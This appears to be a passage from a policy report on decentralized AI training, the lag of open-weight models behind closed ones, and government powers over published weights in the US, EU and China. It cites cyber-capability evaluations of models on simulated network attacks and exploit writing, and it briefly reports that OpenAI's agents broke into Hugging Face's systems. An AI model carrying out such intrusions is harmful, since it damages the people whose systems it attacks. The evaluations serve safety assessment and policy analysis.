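Covenant-72B is by far the best of these models with comparable results. Lidin and colleagues tested several on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and Consilience scored 24.2, no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly more than two models of similar size trained in data centers, Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6) and LLM360's K2 (65.5). Training Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice as much as training Covenant-72B.

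The comparison makes Covenant-72B look somewhat better than it is. Its developers ran the tests, and the three models were trained on different data, so the scores don't show how much compute the method wasted. Covenant-72B did worse than both data-center models on four of the seven tests. After further training as a chat assistant, it solved 64 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79 percent for K2's chat version. Llama 2 is also an older model, from 2023. According to Import AI, people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

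Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest run by compute as of October 2026, although several groups have since announced something larger. Orion-100B has more weights, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days to save money, when it had processed a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The company chose and paid for all 48 chips, in five American data centers, so the run was closer to distributed than to decentralized training. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, which trained at about 65 percent of the speed of a data center.

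0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 with the telephone company China Mobile. As with Orion-100B, the number of weights alone does not show how much compute the training used. 0G Labs said in March 2026 that it had begun retraining the model in public.

The most ambitious plan came from the people who took over Covenant-72B's old subnet on Bittensor. According to BlockEden.xyz, they committed in May 2026 to training a model with a trillion weights. That is 14 times as many as Covenant-72B has, and with 14 times as much text, the run would need about 190 times the compute. Covenant-72B's participants processed about 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, which comes to about 80 days for the whole run. The same machines would have needed about 40 years for the larger model. Teutonic-I 10B, which the subnet published in August,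 has about a hundredth as many weights as the planned model.

Small runs are becoming cheap. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release for a Bittensor conference, mentions a model with 8 billion weights that the Chutes team trained on consumer graphics cards for $6,500. At the price Cruz quotes, $6,500 would pay for one Covenant-72B participant for 130 hours.

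Donated chips in a single place have so far achieved more than chips pooled over the internet. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, is training a model on 18 trillion tokens, using 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife provided the computing power, and the main part of the training should end on December 1. By the same formula, the run will take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, which hold 72 chips each. A group that can get about 800 modern chips in one building has little reason to pool chips over the internet.

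Training a language model from scratch is also the hardest kind of training to do over slow connections. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a finished model's reasoning, is easier to spread across many computers. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor what worked. Most of the computers only produce attempts, and they can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 contributing computers, according to Epoch AI. The computers that produced attempts did four times as much computation as those that adjusted the weights.

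Nous Research has also moved away from large runs. It called Consilience proof that the method works at scale, and announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that its network would run several smaller training projects in parallel. It has since used the network to improve an existing model. Its *Hermes Agent* page lists the improved model as roughly equal to an earlier Nous model twice its size.

### Whether pools could catch up with the largest companies

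In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute at the frontier was growing about 5-fold a year.

If both trends continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and a gap of 1,000 closes after

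ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5.0 years,

around the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000, so the difference probably comes from rounding. The growth rate matters much more. If decentralized runs grew 10 times a year instead of 20, catching up would take ten years, and if they grew only 5 times a year, they would never catch up.

The latest runs suggest that the compute used in the largest run is growing closer to 5 times a year than 20. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the record grew eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. If it had grown 20 times a year since INTELLECT-1, somebody would by now have completed a run of about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Two records are weak evidence of a trend, and a larger run may be under way. But a slowdown is plausible because the early growth started from tiny projects, which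 can easily multiply their number of chips.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated the computing power of these networks. It estimated Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/300 that of a frontier data center. But Covenant-72B's training compute averages about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second over 80 days, or about 1/4,000 that of the same data center. The reason for the difference is unclear.

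Slow connections are unlikely to limit growth. Epoch AI calculates that if Prime Intellect had compressed INTELLECT-1's exchanges as far as newer methods allow, it could have trained a model eight times larger over the same links. Developers usually increase the amount of text in proportion to the number of weights, so that model would have taken 64 times as much compute. Finding enough chips is harder. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with about 300,000 in each of the largest data centers. Many of the others may stand idle for long periods, but their owners would have to be willing to contribute them.

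Folding@home shows how much computing power volunteers will contribute. The project used their computers to simulate proteins for medical research, and at its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. In 100 days, that would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable to the compute used to train GPT-4 and above the EU's threshold of 10^25. This is a generous estimate for training, because Folding@home's computers worked on separate problems and did not have to wait for each other. If training across so many participants were six times less efficient than in a data center, the pool would achieve about as much as a data center does with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

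Paid networks may reach this scale sooner than volunteer ones. BlockEden.xyz reports that Gensyn, a marketplace for AI computing, had by its own count the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s when its network opened in April 2026. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would provide about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, close to Folding@home's peak. But a marketplace divides its chips among many customers.

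Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will build for a decentralized network when they can make money from it. Epoch AI values the machines and buildings of Bitcoin's miners at about $30 billion. Mining machines can't train AI models, but the same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The leading decentralized training companies had raised $145 million by mid-2025, about 1/200 as much. Bitcoin's miners receive a currency that many people want to own. To attract as much investment, a training network would have to find people willing to pay as much for its models or its tokens.

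From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their fast growth could therefore last another three to six years. The factors seem reasonable, but the number of years does not follow from them. Runs are growing 20-fold a year, and at that rate they would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Growth would last three to six years if runs grew 4-fold a year, but that is the rate at which the gap with the frontier is closing. To catch up after five years, runs would have to grow by a factor of 20^5, or about three million, and even a network as large as Bitcoin would allow only a factor of 5,000. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that pools will not catch up with the frontier this decade, is therefore more likely to be right than its figures suggest.

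All of this assumes that the largest companies' training runs keep growing, which an international agreement might prevent. If the frontier stayed where it was in December 2025, decentralized runs would have to grow only 1,000-fold to reach it. That would take 2.3 years if they grew 20-fold a year, or 4.3 years if they grew 5-fold. Reaching the frontier would also take far more chips than Folding@home had, though fewer than the money in Bitcoin could buy.

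### Reaching a fixed level of capability

Governments that worry about a particular danger, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons, need to know when a pool could train such a model, regardless of how far ahead the largest companies are by then. Developers keep finding better training methods, model designs and data (algorithmic progress), so a pool would need less compute each year to reach the same capability.

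Suppose that the necessary compute falls by a factor r every year. A capability that takes C₀ today will then take only C after

t = ln(C₀ ÷ C) ÷ ln(r) years.

If a capability requires 10^26 FLOP (the American threshold) today, developers will be able to reach it with 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years if r is 3, or after 2.6 years if r is 6. Both rates are assumptions. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would keep developers from this capability only until then.

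Algorithmic progress does little to help pools catch up with the largest companies, because those companies benefit from it too. But it reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of capability, so pools would get there sooner than through growth in their compute alone. The table shows how long pools' training runs, starting from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would take to reach the capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today.

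| Yearly growth of the largest decentralized run | Necessary compute falls 3x a year | Necessary compute falls 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 5x | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 20x | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |

Reaching the capability in these times would take far less growth than catching up with the frontier. With fivefold growth each year and the slower algorithmic progress, the final run would use about 10^25 FLOP, half of what Folding@home could have supplied in 100 days at its peak. Even if no pool ever grew beyond Covenant-72B, the capability would come within reach in three to five years.

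The table probably overestimates how quickly the pools could progress. A sixfold loss from adding participants would delay the slowest case by 1.6 years and the fastest by about four and a half months. Pools can also use only the improvements they know about, and the largest companies may keep their best methods secret. Some improvements may not work over slow connections. No one knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires. It may take much more than 10^26 FLOP, or a specialized model may need much less.

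A pool can also start from an existing model. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and published, so INTELLECT-2's contributors only had to supply the computing power to improve that model.

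## What small developers gain from published models

A published model saves a small developer the most expensive part of the work. Most small developers therefore start from one. Prime Intellect, for example, built INTELLECT-2 on QwQ-32B, and few of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey trained models from scratch.

### The cost of training and the cost of fine-tuning

DeepSeek-V3, which the company DeepSeek published in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose a hospital's research group fine-tunes it on 5,000 clinical notes of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens. The model uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so by the formula 6ND the fine-tuning takes

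6 × 37 billion × 15 million ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP,

or a millionth of the original training.

A machine with eight A100s, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would do the arithmetic for this fine-tuning in just under an hour, but would need about 105 years to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues put Amazon's five-year price for such a machine at $650,000, which is about $15 an hour. At that rate, the fine-tuning costs $14 and the original training costs $14 million, excluding salaries, failed attempts and data preparation. DeepSeek-V3 is also too large for the memory of one such machine, so the group would have to rent several for a shorter time or, more likely, choose a smaller model.

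Fine-tuning on so little text teaches a model a narrow task, such as writing reports in the hospital's format, but does little for its general ability. Larger improvements take more compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and Epoch AI puts the total for the May 2025 version of R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The additional training accounted for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP of that, about a fifth of the compute used to train V3. The model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, rose from 133 to 142. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by about 8 points.

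DeepSeek got a large improvement from a fifth more compute, but that extra compute was still about one and a half times the amount used to train Covenant-72B. Few small developers could have done the same. They can fine-tune on a scale between the hospital's and DeepSeek's, and they can use R1 itself, which DeepSeek also published.

Companies continue to improve models by training existing ones further. Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It has the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, from June, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning training after the main run.

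### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Post-training consists largely of two methods, and neither needs the fast links that ordinary training requires. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model on them. The weaker model learns to give similar answers, often including the reasoning behind them, with much less computation than it would need to learn the same skills from raw text.

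Distillation suits scattered computers because the strong model does not change while it produces the answers. Each contributor can download it once, work alone for days and send back text. Someone with a small cluster can then do the training in one place. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts, so contributors have to download new weights from time to time. For a model the size of QwQ-32B, each download is about 64 gigabytes and takes about an hour and a half at 100 megabits per second. Contributors upload far less, because an attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text. A gradient for the same model, at 32 bits per number, is 128 gigabytes.

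Kryś and colleagues likewise consider post-training particularly well suited to decentralized projects, but they note that in later tests by other researchers, INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the decentralized procedure caused this, because reinforcement learning has produced doubtful gains elsewhere too.

Developers can also distill closed models by paying for access and saving the answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies made much of their progress this way, which several of them deny. Companies with closed models defend against distillation by hiding the models' reasoning from customers, and Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026. These companies can also close the account of a customer whose questions look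 like an attempt at distillation. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this, because it never sees the questions.

Even when nobody interferes with distillation, the weaker model can learn only what the stronger model's answers contain, and those answers may have gaps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, is strong in most respects but did poorly at writing code that exploits security flaws. The Decoder, a news site, suggests distillation as a possible reason.

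### How far published models trail closed ones

How much a published model helps a small developer depends on how good the model is. Analysts usually measure this as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same level. Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, by taking the best open-weight model available that day and finding the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025.

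That method counts a near tie as catching up. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too short for two other reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Companies with closed models also sometimes don't release their best ones.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open-weight and closed models on one dangerous skill, attacking computer systems. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that take an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also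 had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests and the networks had no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its results cover only cyber skills and don't show how far open-weight models trail in other areas, such as biology.

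Other estimates differ even for the same model. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on the short cyber tasks, while a May evaluation by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind in overall capability. Two later estimates, for other models, also differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October finding that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

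| Estimate | Open-weight model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available on each day | General | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

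A lag of three to eight months fits all of these. It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI saw it narrow, while Tom's Hardware reports that it may grow to nine months for Chinese models, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and companies with closed models have made distillation harder.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability if the closed models have just improved a lot. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI had seen. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network,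 Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Even with an eight-month lag, a volunteer group that downloads a published model is much closer to the frontier than one that trains its own. Covenant-72B, which was trained by a pool, was only about as good as a data-center model from 2023, which put it years behind the frontier.

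All these lags were measured while everybody's models were improving. If an agreement stopped the closed companies and let publishers continue below some limit, the publishers would catch up. That limit might have to be low. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, is within 2 points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold. OpenAI may have used about eleven times as much for GPT-5 half a year earlier, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative.

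### Why publication is permanent

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening every user was too complicated, so Anthropic took both models offline for everybody, as the newspaper Dawn reports. It could do that because it kept the weights on its own servers.

Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3. It can delete the weights from its website and stop offering the model to its own customers, but people who downloaded the weights still have them and can pass them on, and nobody has a list of these people. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its publisher thought, the publisher can release a better version, but users don't have to install it. AISI adds that the publisher can no longer monitor what people do with the model or ban those who misuse it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

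Hardware still limits what users can do. According to Willison, Moonshot gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip has 288 gigabytes and Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has 144, so one copy takes ten of Nvidia's chips or twenty of Huawei's, before counting the memory for users' conversations. Serving thousands of people at once takes many copies, and governments can find the clusters that run them. Kryś and colleagues conclude that publishing a model does not by itself spread its capabilities widely, because running it at scale requires expensive clusters.

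That argument works better for mass use than for a single dangerous use. Somebody who wants to run a large model for a few days can pay a company that hosts it. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models AISI tested. In an October report that Epoch AI lists among its work on open-weight models, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions without those fixes, for about $1,000 each. A host could notice such a customer if its government required it to look and it did, but nobody would notice a group with its own ten chips.

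Hobbyists with one graphics card have to use much smaller models. Tom's Hardware reports that on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, the best closed model scored 65, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can often run at home, scored 20. The models people can run at home are also improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

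### The publisher and the user

A government that wants to limit what small developers can do has its best opportunity before somebody publishes the weights, when it has only one company to deal with, usually a well-known one. Moonshot, for example, is based in Beijing, and the Chinese government could have stopped its release of Kimi K3 with a single order. TechInformed notes that Moonshot published the model under a custom license that lets others run it on their own machines.

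Once a model's weights are published, a government would have to find everyone with a copy to control their use, and most of those people live in other countries. Small developers are therefore hard to oversee, but they get nearly all their capability from developers who are easy to oversee. A state may also have little control over what its own hobbyists can do. If China permits a release, the United States cannot honestly promise that no American will fine-tune the model, whatever its own laws on publishing weights.

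The argument depends on large companies continuing to publish their models, and some have already become less willing. Dawn says Meta has stepped back from openness, and Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen 4. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China will not want models as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to be open either.

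If one publisher stops, others could take its place, at least for a while. On December 1, 2026, Amazon published the weights of a model named Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese company had stopped publishing that week and withdrawn its models, small developers would have lost nothing immediately, because they would have kept the copies they had. Without those copies, they would have fallen back about three months, to Ergo.

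If the Americans stopped publishing models as well, the existing ones would slowly become outdated. Without improvements, a three-month lag would grow to fifteen months after a year. Post-training would close part of that gap. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, still builds on V3 and scores 13 points higher on the Epoch AI index, using about a quarter more compute. But DeepSeek is a company with a large cluster, and a volunteer group would probably improve the model less.

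Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if the usual publishers close their models. Replacing those models would take time. Kimi K2.5 used 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the largest pooled run grows fivefold a year, a pool will match Kimi K2.5's compute in about a year and a half. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, a pool will match its capability in 11 months. Kimi K2.5 would by then be one to two years old, and better models are already available. A pool would do better to keep improving the last good published model.

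New base models could also come from research institutions. The open project Marin is training its current model with about three-quarters of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. It runs on donated chips, and the American government could find both the donor and the researchers. So even without the large companies, the most capable new open-weight models would probably come from people a state can identify for some years. Publishers would become as hard to reach as users only if decentralized computing pools outgrew donated clusters.

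### What users would lose

Stopping publication would also take away benefits that closed models can't easily provide. AISI lists several, although it also warns about the risks. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending patient data to an outside company, and adapt the model to its work. It pays only for the computing. The developer can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Customers of Fable 5, a closed model, lost access to it in June. Haitham Mengad, who runs an AI music start-up, told Dawn that losing Fable made him see how dependent he had become on it.

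Researchers need a model's weights for some safety work, because a company's question-and-answer service does not let them look inside the model. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open-weight models for this reason. Weights also let outsiders test a model without its developer's cooperation. AISI ran its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on other companies' servers.

Open-weight models compete with closed ones on price, as the costs of AISI's tests show, and customers have noticed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June 2026, according to Dawn. Kryś and colleagues also mention the argument that people and countries will lose economic and political power if they can use AI only on the terms of a few companies. If an agreement ended the publication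 of models, countries without a leading AI company would depend on the countries that have one.

Whether openness also improves security is more disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that models which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using closed models, before attackers get the same skills without safeguards. With a lag of three to eight months, a hospital that updates its systems once a year would not be ready.

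## How far governments can reach people who publish code and weights

A government cannot always legally stop a company from publishing its weights. American law strongly protects publication, European law imposes duties on those who publish, and Chinese law lets officials decide whether to allow it. No court has yet decided a case about someone who published weights against a government's wishes. The nearest precedents concern encryption software in the 1990s and Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency.

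### The United States

American export law mostly does not restrict public information. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, do not apply to unclassified technology or software that someone has published, for example on a public website. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research that its authors are free to publish and intend to publish. A professor can therefore put weights from such research online without a license, even though people in China will download them.

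In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export control aimed at weights. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, but the rule excluded every model whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The government has more power over weights that a company has not published. In June 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the directive required a license before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could have the models. It treated the use of a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export, which is a debatable reading of the law. The department withdrew the directive within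 four weeks, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026).

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint before publication is the upload. Until then the weights are unpublished, so the department could presumably send a company like Meta the kind of directive it sent Anthropic. But that would forbid the company to publish, and the company could answer that the Constitution protects publishing.

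The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to require people to get permission before they speak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them. But a training program produces the weights, nobody can read billions of them, and most people who download them only want to run the model.

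Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them because of what they do. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a short program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. (The program remained easy to find elsewhere.) A court could reason the same way about a model that helps people build biological weapons. It would have more difficulty upholding a rule that covered every model above some amount of training compute, whatever the model could do.

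Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, whichever way the courts decide. In earlier licensing cases, judges have asked for clear criteria, a short deadline for the official's decision and a quick route to court. These safeguards would slow a regulator down but would not prevent it from refusing a license for a dangerous model. A treaty would not remove the need for them, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government cannot use an international agreement to escape constitutional limits.

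Universities have some extra protection under state law. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer to the extent that they do academic research. The legislature amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, which counts revenue. Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so a revenue test alone would not exempt them. For now an exemption has little practical effect, because no university has trained a model with close to 10^26 operations.

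American officials have also considered restricting models that foreigners publish. Citing Axios, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a combination of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models on security grounds. OpenAI and many other technology companies signed a letter against regulating open-weight models, but the Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese ones.

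A selective ban would work mainly against American companies that host the banned model. Microsoft and Google sell access to Chinese open-weight models, and both would obey. Someone with a copy on a private machine could keep using it unnoticed. The ban might also fail in court. The statute that presidents usually rely on to block foreign transactions has an exception for "informational materials", and judges used that exception in 2020 to suspend Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether the exception covers weights.

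The United States has had more effect on Chinese publishers by restricting their access to chips. Since November 19, 2026, operators of certain data centers outside China have needed a license to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered there. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already renting to these companies must obtain permission by February 17, 2027. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign providers. If it loses them all, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same sources expect Z.ai's next large model to be delayed into 2027, partly because of the chip rule and partly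 because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. These insiders made their forecasts a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the "provider", the person or organization that develops a model and places it on the European market, even from abroad. It exempts researchers and open-source developers from some or all of these duties. It does not require anyone to get permission before publishing a model.

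The EU AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university lab can therefore train what it likes under the act as long as the model stays in the lab, but it loses the exemption if it offers the model to everybody. The Swiss team behind Apertus published the documents that the act asks of providers, although Switzerland is not in the EU. The team trained Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A successor with twice the training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP and fall under the rules for models with systemic risk.

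The exemption for open-source models frees a developer from only two duties, which are to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. To qualify, it must publish the weights and a description of the model's architecture, under a license that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or if the model poses systemic risk.

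Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, these duties reach few small developers. The guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose if its training used at least about 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B, with 4.8 × 10^23, would count, but INTELLECT-1, with 6 × 10^22, would not. Somebody who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The hospital group that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 uses a millionth of the original compute, so it would not become a provider. A hobbyist who posts a model for free may fall outside the act, since placing something on the market requires commercial activity.

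Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the market. Google would take such an order seriously, but for Covenant-72B the Commission would first have to decide whether the provider was the company Covenant AI, which has left the project, or the people who contributed chips. It could order the host to take the files down in Europe.

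### China

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) points out that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights by law or simply by telling it to. Webster infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will close the models to keep them from dissidents, because anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China already has to pass identity checks and use monitored platforms. He thinks a cyber threat to China itself is more likely to change officials' minds.

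The government has since begun to write down a procedure. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions under which the core technology of a large model would need a license. Any one of these is enough:

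- training took at least 10^26 FLOP,
- the model has at least two trillion weights,
- the model ranks among the top ten in the world in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would meet the second condition. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion and would not, though it might meet the third. A company cannot be sure about the third condition in advance, because its rank on the day of export depends on what competitors have released by then. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal adds in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that core technology includes versions saved partway through training, source code and training methods, so a company could need a license without handing over a finished model.

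The draft restricts open publication much less than these thresholds suggest. Technology that is already in the public domain would be exempt. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints a question-and-answer text in which the Ministry of Commerce promises companies that open-source their AI technology an automatic license, granted more or less on filing. Foreigners could also use a restricted model over the internet, since the ministry does not count that as an export, though installing the model on servers abroad would count.

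A Chinese company would still have to file before its first upload, and the ministry could stop clearing such filings at any time. The Straits Times' opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal from Beijing that it can shut off the flow of open models. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute is unsure what immediate clearance will mean in practice. He expects that the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

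The public consultation ended on November 15, and the ministries had not issued a final catalogue by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state media commentary published two days after the deadline, defended the draft and did not mention any changes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still calls the draft a proposal.

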